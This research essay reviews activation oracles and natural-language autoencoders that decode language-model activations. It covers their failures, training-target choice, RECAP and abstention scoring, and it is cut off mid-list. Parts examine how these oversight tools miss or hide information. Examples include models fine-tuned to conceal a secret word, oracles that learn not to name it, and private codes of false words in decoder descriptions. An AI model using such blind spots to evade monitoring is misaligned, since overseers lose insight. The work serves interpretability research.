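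If the text-only model succeeds where the decoder fails, the answer was in the text but was lost somewhere between the text and the decoder's output. In Denamganaï's test, a language model that read the conversation achieved 92% to 100% of the possible gain. When it read NLA descriptions instead, it achieved 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The verbalizer may not be the main problem, because methods that read the activation directly, including a linear probe, achieved no more than about 30%. The details that separated true accounts from false ones were therefore hard to get from the activation with any of these methods. However, the probe only predicted a general summary of the conversation, so it was a weak test for single details.

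Denamganaï got a different result when testing whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the text. Running the model again without the hint gave the correct label. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA descriptions left it out. They never mentioned the hint, and a language model reading them recovered little of the information.

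### Ranking scores in place of yes or no

An oracle's bias toward answering "No" can hide even a perfect signal. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 5% for honest conversations and 20% for sycophantic ones, it will answer "No" to all of them, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly.

This is why the original oracle had an accuracy of only 0.50 on sycophancy but an AUC of 0.83, which is the chance that it scores a sycophantic case above an honest one. Bauer and colleagues think the same tendency largely explains near-chance results like those in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They also found that rewording the question changes AUC much less than accuracy. For an oracle like this, choosing a better cut-off on some labelled examples may recover much of the lost accuracy without retraining.

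A good ranking score doesn't show where the signal came from, so it needs the same comparisons with unrelated activations and with a text-only model. Denamganaï ranks accounts within each conversation, which shows whether the evidence separates true accounts from false ones in that conversation. A monitor that uses one cut-off for all conversations also needs scores that are comparable between conversations, which this ranking doesn't test.

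For a free-text answer, one can check the probability the decoder assigns to the correct word, or that word's rank among the alternatives. If the correct word ranks second for most activations but far lower for unrelated activations, the decoder has extracted information that its output doesn't show.

### Oracles that stop naming a concept

Training can also teach an oracle to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and then trained oracles on their activations. An oracle trained on the model that hides "leaf" became worse at detecting "leaf", although one might expect it to become especially good at this.

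The effect was clearest for models that gave clues to their word without naming it. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. A test on one model hiding both "leaf" and "moon" showed that the failure came from the oracle. The oracle trained on the model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the model hiding "moon" did the reverse.

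The information was still present in the oracle's own late-layer activations. A probe on them could identify the hidden word far more often than chance, even though the oracle's output layer often ranked that word poorly. Removing the fine-tuned changes from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle partly restored the word's probability. The failing oracles were often confident in some other word, so low confidence would not have reliably identified the failures.

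Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their probes on the target models may have learned to recognize each fine-tuned copy instead of the word it was hiding, because activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and test data. The oracle trained on the original Qwen is better evidence that the word was readable, because its training did not include the fine-tuned copies.

They show where in the oracle the word gets lost, but not exactly why. One possible reason is that the hidden word left a trace in every training activation while the training answers were unrelated to it, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, a training target can cause problems by omitting something the activation always contains, as well as by including something it lacks. The experiment covered one model family and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that refused to give clues.

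### Dingeto's audit of texts with known contents

Diagnosis is difficult on ordinary text because nobody knows what each activation contains. Dingeto avoided this problem by training small language models on stories made from templates. In one set, each story names a customer, a shop and an item, then a payment method and an outcome. The NLA reads the activation of a token between the item and the payment method. The payment method and outcome come after that token and are chosen at random, so its activation can't contain them.

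Every NLA description included all five items. As expected, the descriptions were no better than chance on the two that came later. They were also often wrong about items that were present. A fresh probe could recover some of these items 55% to 72% of the time, but they appeared correctly in only 15% to 26% of descriptions. Dingeto calls this a readout gap (the information was not reported), as opposed to a storage gap (the information was absent).

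Dingeto also used probes to check individual claims, flagging a claim when a probe was more than 90% confident of a different answer. Every flagged claim was false, but the probes flagged only 27 of the 733 false claims about items from before the token, because they were rarely that confident. A probe may show that a decoder is leaving information out in general without identifying which of its claims are wrong.

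Using the synthetic texts, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false words in a description that the reconstructor relies on. One story was about Mia in a forest with a compass, but the description put her in a market with a mirror. Dingeto changed one word of the description at a time and measured the change in the reconstruction score. Replacing "Mia", which was correct, barely changed the score, while replacing "market" or "mirror" lowered it by about 0.1.

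Such a code can arise because the two halves of an NLA train together. If the verbalizer always writes "mirror" for a compass, the reconstructor can learn to turn "mirror" back into the activation for a compass. Denamganaï proves that swapping word meanings this way leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, provided the reconstructor undoes the swap. A code can even use a claim about something the activation doesn't contain. In Mia's story, the reconstruction also depended on the false claim that she went on to paint, although the text didn't mention her activity until later, so the word "paint" must have been carrying some other information.

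To test for codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions. For the items involved in codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training and in none with Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, which trains the target model to keep chosen content readable.

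Private codes may be less common in full-size NLAs. Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two released NLAs. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B showed no sign of a private code, while the NLA for Gemma-3-12B showed some. Both were poor at separating true accounts from false ones, so private codes weren't the main reason for that failure.

### The same audit on a released NLA

Dingeto also audited the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. A language model changed one specific claim at a time in the NLA's descriptions, and Dingeto measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% made the reconstruction noticeably worse when changed, or between 1.6% and 4.2% depending on how large a drop counts as noticeable.

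This doesn't mean that only 2% of the claims were true, since a true claim can leave the reconstruction unchanged. Dingeto also calls the 2% a lower bound, because reconstruction isn't very sensitive to single claims. In a check using a topic that the activation was known to contain, a similar method detected the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7% or 8%, which is still low. (The comparison is rough, since a topic and a detail may not be equally easy to detect.)

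Errors can also go in the other direction. The first language model Dingeto tried for the edits often rewrote more than the one claim, which made claims seem about seven times as important to the reconstruction as they were. Dingeto switched to a model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

The reconstruction depends on the gist of the description. Paraphrasing a description lowered its score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking its content words lowered it to 0.04.

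To find out why the details were missing, Dingeto trained linear probes on the activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18%. The rate for specific facts was the same from layer 16 to layer 27 and at every position tested. In 316 cases where the NLA made a false claim, Dingeto also checked whether the correct word was among the 50 that the model's own output layer ranked highest. It was in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads, and in 10.1% at layer 27.

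Dingeto concludes that the details were largely absent from the activation. Linear probes can't establish that, but the practical conclusion for choosing training targets is the same. None of the methods Dingeto tried could recover most of these details, so a verbalizer trained to state them would mostly learn to guess. With the synthetic NLAs, by contrast, probes often succeeded where the descriptions failed, so better training could have helped.

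### When scores stop improving

Changes in scores during training provide another clue to why a decoder misses. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their evaluation scores, averaged over 12 runs, through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. After gains in the first 100 steps, some scores kept rising while others stayed flat or fell. Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why useful information might not appear in the descriptions.

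One possible reason a decoder misses information is that the activations don't contain it. This may be why scores stayed flat on the age of a blog's author and on whether a hint had misled Qwen, the target model. Neither longer training nor giving the NLA activations from more layers and positions helped. Even Opus 4.8 was much worse at guessing authors' ages from the text than at guessing their native language or a book's period, so Qwen's activations may contain little about age. In the hint test, Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. The label was whether Qwen would have answered that last question differently without the square. Bazzani and Mossing cite other work in which activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how changes to a prompt would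 affect a model's behaviour.

Another explanation is that the activations contain the information but training doesn't reward the NLA for reporting it. This fits the late decline in the scores for a book's period and for the technique behind a mathematical answer. The target model doesn't change during this training, so its activations must still contain whatever the NLA could report at step 100.

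The last explanation is that training does reward reporting the information, but the NLA hasn't yet learned to do it. Scores for hidden words and for concepts injected into the target model rose for most of the run, which suggests that more or better training would help.

A score that falls or keeps rising is therefore good evidence that the information was available, but a flat score can't establish that it was absent. Denamganaï's probes, for example, could detect from activations whether a hint had caused an answer, even though NLA descriptions hardly revealed it. Those experiments don't refute Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion, because they used different models and a different kind of hint. Probing the activations from Bazzani and Mossing's own hint test would be a more direct check.

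### Reading the results together

| Result | Most likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds, and the decoder ranks cases well but answers wrongly | Not reported: the decoder's cut-off or default answer hides the signal | Whether the ranking survives with unrelated activations |
| A probe succeeds, but the decoder ranks cases no better than chance | Not reported: the decoder hasn't learned to read the information, or has learned to leave it out | Whether the probe used a shortcut |
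| A linear probe fails, but a nonlinear one succeeds | Inaccessible to linear decoders | Whether this decoder can learn it from the data available |
| Probes fail on this activation but succeed at another layer or position | Absent or inaccessible in the decoder's current input | Whether the decoder improves with the other input |
| Probes fail everywhere, but a text-only model succeeds | Absent or inaccessible, so treat the label as unrecoverable for now | Whether the probes had enough examples |
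| The decoder's score is the same with no activation or an unrelated one | The decoder answers from the question or its own knowledge | What a fresh probe finds |
| A text-only model does as well as the decoder | Correct answers may come from text inversion | Whether answers change when the text stays the same but the model differs |

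## Choosing and rewriting the training targets

If no probe can recover a label from the activation, further training on that label mostly teaches the decoder to guess. A builder can drop such labels, rewrite them, give the decoder more activations to read, or train the target model to keep the missing content.

### Dropping what the decoder can't learn

Pointwise V-information (PVI) is the number of bits by which an input lowers the loss on the correct label. The builder can score every example by PVI and drop those below zero.

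Zhang and colleagues tried this on preference data, where each example pairs a better reply to a user with a worse one. They scored the examples with a small language model, T5-base, and trained a larger one, Mistral-7B, on the examples the filter kept. On a dataset about harmless replies, the filter dropped 8,000 of 43,000 examples. The trained model then gave the better reply the higher probability in 64.6% of test pairs, compared with 60.4% without a filter and 60.7% when they dropped the same number at random. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the filter dropped nearly half the examples but hardly changed this figure (55.5% against 55.1%), so the main benefit was less training.

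They also trained on equal slices of UltraFeedback, sorted by PVI. The lowest slice helped least, but the middle and upper-middle slices helped more than the top one. Gekhman and colleagues' result on maybe-known facts also suggests that the easiest examples aren't the most useful.

Filtering on the scores of single examples can also damage calibration, because a score depends on the label as well as the activation. In the version of the persona example where every activation points to a persona that is right 70% of the time, the other 30% of examples are labeled with a different persona and have negative scores, so the filter drops them. A decoder trained on the remainder learns to name the persona the activation points to with complete confidence, but it is still wrong on 30% of new conversations.

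One can avoid this by using average scores to keep or drop whole groups, such as all questions of one type about activations from one part of the conversation. Each group then keeps its natural mix of labels. More generally, a filter does not harm calibration on the inputs it keeps if it depends only on the activation and the question. To score every example on held-out data, one can split the data into five parts and score each part with decoders trained on the other four.

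The larger danger is discarding examples that are hard but recoverable. Filtering targets with a short pilot run takes little compute, but it might remove targets that a decoder learns late. Bauer and colleagues saw most of their oracles' improvement within the first 10% of training, whereas Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs kept getting better at naming hidden words for most of their training. A filter based on a fully trained decoder can also remove recoverable targets. The oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* failed on the word that was present throughout their training, even though another oracle could usually name it.

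A fresh probe is a safer test, although using a linear one will exclude anything stored nonlinearly. This may matter little for narrow tasks. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on a set of such tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

A PVI filter also favours labels that a decoder can get from nearby words, because those are easy to predict. Giving both decoders the question and the nearby text, as in conditional probing, corrects for this. Where the evidence is mixed, down-weighting a group of examples means the decoder may still learn to read the information. If the information is absent, though, the decoder still learns to guess, but those examples affect its training less.

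### Questions about reasoning the model hasn't written yet

Bauer and colleagues replaced LatentQA instead of filtering it. They doubt that activations contain many of its answers. They also object that its questions are about details of a prompt rather than the target model's own reasoning, and that o1, which wrote the data, is outdated.

Their first doubt doesn't apply to all of LatentQA. Pan and colleagues tested their decoder on dialogues in which a hidden system prompt told the target model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the decoder's training data. They gave the decoder only the activations over the user's messages and asked it for the assistant's most famous discovery. GPT-4 identified the right scientist from the decoder's answers 18.7 percentage points more often than it did from the whole dialogue, including the target model's replies. Activations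 over a user's message can therefore contain a good deal of information about a persona, even if they don't contain every detail that o1 made up about it.

Bauer and colleagues propose solvability and targetedness as principles for their own questions. A question is solvable if the activations contain what a decoder needs to answer it, and targeted if the decoder can't answer it by text inversion. They tell Claude Sonnet 4.6 to aim for both when it writes questions about the second part of a chain of thought. The decoder has to answer these questions from activations over the first part.

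Sonnet judges both properties by reading, and nobody measured whether the activations contain the answers. Bauer and colleagues themselves warn that language models are "not very good at generating or discriminating good AO [activation oracle] questions" and recommend reading the data by hand.

Resampling the target model from the split would measure part of this. Suppose Sonnet asks which value of n the target model will try next. If the model tries 7 in 18 of 20 continuations, the text so far largely determines the answer. If it tries 3, 7 and 12 about equally often, the label is mostly chance and the question should be dropped. A researcher could then give the text before the split to a text-only model and drop the questions it answers easily. Even a question that passes both tests might be unanswerable from a single activation, so the researcher would still have to check that with a probe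 or a trial decoder.

The second test may remove many targets. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task using the preceding text instead of activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this result strong evidence.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the text for context prediction, where the oracle predicts the tokens around an activation. They replaced the web text and conversations used by Karvonen and colleagues with reasoning that the target model had generated. Suppose the target model gives "tea" a probability of 80% and "coffee" 20%. Text sampled from the model follows those probabilities, so the best decoder trained on it learns to output them. If the people who wrote the web text chose each drink half the time in such sentences, the best decoder trained on their text learns to output 50% for each, which reflects the writers'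 choices rather than the model's probabilities.

To measure the effects, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests for oracles on which chance scores 0:

| Recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, with the target model's own text for context prediction | 0.274 |
| Original, with the new questions in place of LatentQA | 0.310 |
| All changes, including more layers and stronger injection of the activations | 0.435 |

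The gains in capability were reported as marginal, and a conference abstract describes the improvements in hallucination and vagueness as "modest but significant". The new questions at first made hallucination worse, probably because the oracle's answers became more specific and so easier to prove wrong. With the later changes, the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but about 6 points of that gain came from injecting the activations more strongly, which is unrelated to the targets.

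The gain from the new questions doesn't show the effect of solvability alone either, because the swap also changed the questions' subject, the model that wrote them and the underlying text. AObench's questions are mostly about the target model's reasoning, like the new questions and unlike LatentQA's, so the gain may partly reflect that similarity. However, the full recipe improved scores on most of AObench's tests.

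In an informal comparison on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, published in a model card hosted by FriendliAI, the new recipe raised the score for specific answers from 0.61 to 0.86, but the score for avoiding obvious falsehoods stayed about the same (0.74 against 0.75). Scores for answers about system prompts fell from 4.55 to 3.64 on one test and from 4.68 to 3.48 on another. According to the card, this happened because the new recipe dropped LatentQA. Several other training settings also differed, but the result still illustrates how removing a whole type of question can worsen answers to it when some of those answers are recoverable.

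Other oracles keep more of the old training mixture. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses one that gets 37.5% of its training examples from context prediction on web text and only 5% from predicting the next step of a chain of thought.

### Rewriting one question

Suppose a training text reads: "The airline had cancelled Elena's 6:40 flight. She made coffee, fed the cat and read the news. Then she rang her brother and asked whether he could". The decoder receives the activation at "could", and the training question is "What time was Elena's flight?"

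The answer is in the first sentence, but it does little to help the target model predict what comes after "could". That prediction depends on the fact that Elena's travel plans have fallen through, because this affects what she might ask her brother to do.

To check, a researcher can write several thousand versions of the story with four equally common flight times, so that guessing the time costs 2 bits. In another set, half the stories have a burst pipe in place of the cancelled flight. Trial decoders trained with and without the activation might then give losses like these (the numbers are invented):

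| Question | Activation from | Loss without activation | Loss with activation | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What time was the flight? | "could" | 2.00 bits | 1.95 bits | 0.05 bits |
| What has gone wrong for Elena? | "could" | 1.00 bit | 0.10 bits | 0.90 bits |
| What time was the flight? | "typed" | 2.00 bits | 0.10 bits | 1.90 bits |

The second row keeps the activation and changes the question. The new answer should contain only what the activation supports, such as "her travel plans fell through". A language model that writes the answer from the full story may well put the 6:40 back in.

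In the last row, the question stays the same, but the researcher adds a sentence, "The refund form asked for the departure time, so she typed", and takes the activation from its last word. The departure time is now useful for predicting the next word, so the target model is more likely to bring it forward. Dingeto's synthetic stories rely on the same effect. The main character's name comes up again after the token where the NLA reads, so the target model has to carry it forward. The place and the object don't come up again, and they fade from the activation.

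The words just before "typed" are the same whatever the flight time, so a decoder can't find the answer by reconstructing only those words. To confirm that the decoder uses the activation, the researcher can swap in the activation from the 9:15 version and see whether the answer changes. The researcher can also keep the original question about "could" in the data by changing its label to an admission that the activation doesn't show the time.

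Both rewrites train the decoder to base its answers on the activation, which is worth doing even if the interesting questions come later. Neither uncovers hidden reasoning, since anyone with the text could answer both questions.

### More layers and more positions

A builder who needs the original answer can give the decoder more activations. The extra activations can't raise the lowest achievable error, since a decoder can ignore them, but they lengthen the input and can make it harder to tell where an answer came from.

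In *Reading Between the Layers*, Niclas Luick gave oracles activations from several layers at once, with a separate placeholder token for each layer and position. On seven yes/no tasks that the oracles hadn't trained on, an oracle for Qwen3-4B that was given three layers beat the single-layer version by about 7 percentage points, and one given six layers beat it by up to 11. The largest gains were in identifying a text's language and telling singular from plural, where accuracy rose from about 60% to 80–90%. Such simple properties may be easiest to read in early layers. If so, one well-chosen layer might do as well for those tasks, but Luick didn't test this.

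Bauer and colleagues report a smaller effect. Using five neighbouring layers raised the AObench score by 0.05, and they think a single layer about 65% of the way through the model gives most of the benefit. They are more negative in their conference abstract, where they report that extra layers lowered the training loss without substantially improving the oracle on other tests. A lower loss may only mean that the oracle got better at predicting surrounding tokens.

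Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA the activations from layers 8 to 35 at one position, but still trained it to reconstruct only layer 24. This NLA was better than the ordinary one at naming hidden words that were easiest to read in early layers, and about as good or better on their other tests. Reconstructing more layers brought no clear benefit.

More positions help when the information is spread through the text. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of positions they gave the oracle. When the oracle had to explain why the target model was about to change course, it needed about 20 positions to match Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it did better.

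The number of placeholder tokens grows quickly, since 20 positions at five layers require 100. Bazzani and Mossing therefore tried compressing the earlier positions. A small attention layer computes a weighted average of all preceding layer-24 activations, with weights that depend on the current activation, and the verbalizer receives the result as a single extra vector. This improved the verbalizer's descriptions of when a book was written, presumably because clues to the period are scattered through the text, but made little difference elsewhere.

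They also tried supplying 12 consecutive positions directly. This helped with the period of a book too, but the descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. To cover long transcripts with less compute, they trained another NLA partly on plain averages over 4 to 256 positions. With wide windows, this NLA named hidden words more often than one trained only on single positions.

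The main drawback is that the decoder can answer by copying. If it receives the activations over "Elena's 6:40 flight", it can answer the question about the time by reproducing that text. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* receives activations from every layer for up to 2,048 tokens, so it can probably reconstruct much of what the target model read. The answers to most questions about the text would then be recoverable, which makes a comparison with a text-only model even more necessary.

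### RECAP: training the target model to keep the answer

Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the activation itself. While the target model trains, linear heads read one of its layers and predict chosen facts about the text, such as which words have appeared recently. Training minimizes

L_LM + w · L_heads,

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_heads is the loss of the heads' predictions, and w sets how much they count. The second term also adjusts the target model's weights, so the model learns to keep the chosen content where a linear probe can find it. Dingeto measures success with fresh probes, because the heads and the model might have adapted to each other.

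In the small models trained on synthetic stories, newly trained probes could recover all the chosen content, and next-token loss rose by only 0.001 nats. As expected, the heads learned nothing about items that came after the token.

Dingeto then applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, an existing language model with 160 million parameters, by continuing its training. The heads had to predict which of a set of common content words had appeared in the last 64 tokens:

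| Words to keep readable | Rise in next-token loss | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 nats | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 nats | 0.97–0.99 |

A rise of 0.010 nats increases the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) by about 1%, and is too small to distinguish from zero across three runs. The rise for 512 words increases perplexity by 15–22%, although that run also gave the heads ten times the weight.

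The heads need well-chosen targets too. In an earlier run with 512 words, most words were absent from most passages, so the heads reached a low loss by predicting "absent" every time. Fresh probes showed no improvement. Giving the rare "present" cases more weight fixed this.

Verbalizers also benefited, but less than probes. About 44% of the context words stated by a verbalizer trained on the RECAP model were correct, compared with 6% for one trained on an ordinary copy. A probe that found the same share of the words was correct about 80% of the time. A larger reconstructor, more injected tokens and a direct reward for truth did not close this gap, so the verbalizer still does not report some readable content.

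The effect faded when Dingeto continued training without the heads. A probe's accuracy at identifying which of the 64 chosen words appeared eight tokens back fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps and to 17% after 2,000. Using the heads at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. On words that Dingeto hadn't chosen, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one.

The main objection to RECAP is that it alters the model being studied, so it can't help someone who has to audit a finished model without changing it. A researcher who wants to know how language models naturally represent a text would find a representation that the heads had put there. Dingeto also accepts that the model may store the chosen content without using it, since patching the activation hardly changed the model's behaviour.

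The objection is weaker if the developer will deploy the RECAP-trained model, because people will use the same model that was studied. But even then, a correct reading shows only that the model stores the content. The model could keep one copy where the probe reads and do its reasoning elsewhere.

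## Training a decoder to abstain, and judging its confidence

Some questions will remain unanswerable from some activations, and users will ask them anyway. An auditor who wants to know which persona a model has adopted can't tell beforehand which activations show it. If the builder drops every unanswerable example from training, the decoder never sees a case where it should decline to answer. The builder can instead keep these examples and relabel them "cannot be determined".

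### Where to put the abstention labels

In the four-persona example, 60% of activations reveal the persona and 40% are recognizably blank. If the builder relabels exactly the blank ones, the best decoder names the right persona on every revealing activation and abstains on every blank one. The lowest possible loss falls from 0.8 bits to 0, because the activation now determines every label.

If the builder instead puts the same number of abstention labels on randomly chosen examples, the best decoder gives "cannot be determined" a 40% probability on every activation. If it samples its answers, it withholds 40% of the personas it could have read. On the blanks, it still names a persona 60% of the time, and three in four of those answers are wrong. Kang and colleagues similarly found that randomly placed "I don't know" labels left abstention unrelated to familiarity.

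Always taking the most likely answer would hide the problem here, because the decoder gives "cannot be determined" 40% on a blank and each persona only 15%. This depends on how many "cannot be determined" labels the builder scattered among the examples. If only 10% of examples get that label, each persona has 22.5% on a blank, and the decoder guesses a persona every time.

As with filtering, the decision to relabel an example should depend on its activation and question, not on whether a trial decoder got that one example right. In the version where every activation points to a persona that is right 70% of the time, relabelling the 30% of examples that a trial decoder misses only teaches the new decoder to abstain at random, and 30% of the answers it gives are still wrong. A better method is to use held-out data to estimate how likely the best answer is to be right for each kind of activation,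 then relabel every example of the kinds where that probability is below a chosen threshold.

The question must not reveal the label either. If every question about a flight time has the label "cannot be determined", the decoder can learn to abstain whenever the question contains "What time" and ignore the activation. In the story about Elena's cancelled flight, the training data should therefore pair the same question with the activation at "typed", which probably holds the time, and with the one at "could", which probably doesn't. Activations from unrelated texts are an easy source of unanswerable examples, but they may only teach the decoder to detect that the question and the activation concern different subjects. That doesn't help when the subject matches and one detail is missing.

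If part of an answer is recoverable, the label can keep that part: "a purge at the Joseon court; the year cannot be determined".

### The threshold scoring rule

The builder still has to decide how likely an answer must be before the decoder should give it. Call this level t. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes abstaining the best choice below t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

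p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as a 2.) Kang and colleagues' rewards of 2 and −3 follow the same rule with t = 0.6 and all points doubled.

On a blank activation with four equally likely personas, any guess has a 25% chance of being right:

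| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | +0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.00 |

The decoder should therefore withhold the guess once t exceeds 0.25. At t = 0.5, a decoder that names the persona when it can and guesses on the blanks averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 points over all conversations, while one that abstains on the blanks averages 0.6. The decoder that guesses still has higher plain accuracy, at 70% compared with 60%.

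The rule rewards correct answers, whatever their source. If 70% of the blanks come from butler conversations, "butler" is the best answer at any t below 0.7, even though the activation adds nothing to the base rate. That may suit someone who only wants correct answers, but anyone who wants to learn what the activation contains should also require that it make the answer more likely than the base rate does.

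### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame accuracy-based grading for much of the hallucination that remains in finished language models. Developers choose between models by their benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 paper give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score that answer below one that contains errors.

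A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

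They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers in every model, but it reduced right answers too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when they are penalized heavily. In this version, abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns 0, which leads to the same decisions and is easier to explain.

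*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this diagnosis, replying that hallucination follows from the architecture of language models, which cannot detect when a statement lacks grounding, so no change in rewards can remove the cause. This goes too far, since a program that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, as Kalai and colleagues had already pointed out. Kang and colleagues' models also learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions once the labels marked those questions. But the objection has some force for activation decoders, because no reward can teach a decoder to tell apart activations that look the same.

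A more practical problem is that models may not follow the stated rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and ignoring the stakes. The four leading models did abstain more as t rose, but Moon notes that at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a model that always abstains.

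Moon also trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, much as a builder might train a decoder. The training targets gave an answer only when the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that wasn't in the training data. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Training with four thresholds made the model answer less as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same added line still stopped it from abstaining. A single run on Qwen2.5-7B did better, scoring higher than always abstaining would at 0.75.

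The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had the model answer every question, asked it in a fresh chat whether each answer was correct, and used labelled examples to convert its replies into probabilities. A program then withheld every answer whose probability was below t. On OLMo 3, this scored higher than the trained abstainer at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.75. At 0.75, it needed about 200 labelled questions to do better than always abstaining, and 100 were too few. The labelled questions also had to resemble the new ones. Across the 12 models, fitting the probabilities on one trivia dataset and applying them to another with more obscure subjects scored worse at 0.75 than always abstaining.

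These results favour choosing one threshold for a decoder in advance and testing its abstention with reworded questions. Moon cites earlier work in which models trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than an external threshold did. In the same work, a model trained to adapt to any stated penalty responded only weakly to it.

### Attempts to train decoders not to guess

No published work appears to have trained an activation oracle on explicit abstention labels. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* describes calibration training as proposed but not yet carried out. The closest attempts reward a decoder for accuracy.

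Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination and vagueness by training oracles on preferences between answers, and then by reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. The preference training was unstable, and the oracles often collapsed into giving much the same output every time. The judge did not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones, even with written criteria. Neither method led to a significant improvement.

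Bazzani and Mossing had more success with their factuality reward for NLAs. Using it for 50 extra steps made claims more accurate, but using it throughout training made descriptions vague and hedged. The judge's instructions help explain both results. Claude Opus 4.8, the judge, scored each description from 1 to 9 and was told to give high credit for specific, correct claims, penalize wrong claims heavily, and give almost no credit for vague statements.

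A vague phrase therefore serves as a way to abstain. If the verbalizer has a 30% chance of naming the right university and a wrong name lowers the score more than a right one raises it, "university setting" scores better on average than any name. Another example text lists the genres of a music release. The ordinary NLA described a music blog in Washington DC, which the quoted text doesn't mention. The NLA that was trained for accuracy throughout wrote "Music listing involving release or artist context" and named many genres that might come next, which is hard to get wrong.

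Some of this vagueness is desirable, since omitting an unsupported city is better than inventing one. But nobody measured which details the activations held, so the longer training may also have removed details that the verbalizer could read. "Cannot be determined" is clearer than a vague description because the reader learns which question has no answer.

The short run had few side effects, though it made the NLA worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the target model. But the judge compares claims with the text, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a genuine reading of the representation. The judge can't check claims about the model's inner state, so those claims don't affect the reward.

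### Agreement between samples

A user can also filter the answers of a finished decoder. Bauer and colleagues tried this on naming a target model's secret word, where a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. They sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least 80% of the answers agreed. Of the answers they kept, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter.

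With the filter, the decoder therefore gives a right answer in about 18% of all cases and a wrong one in about 1%. Without it, the figures are nearly 47% and 53%. Under the threshold scoring rule, filtering scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to t above 0.35. At t = 0.75, the filtered answers average +0.15 points per case and the unfiltered ones −1.14.

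Agreement works as a measure of confidence because the share of samples that give the same answer estimates the probability the decoder assigns to that answer, however the decoder words it. But the filter can only remove answers. If the right word rarely comes up in the samples, more sampling won't produce it.

### Five measures of confidence

Federico Torrielli, Peter Schneider-Kamp and Lukas Galke Poech compared agreement with four other measures in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They used four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 cases for each oracle and measure:

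- The probability the oracle gives to the word it writes.
- The share of twenty sampled answers that agree.
- A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is.
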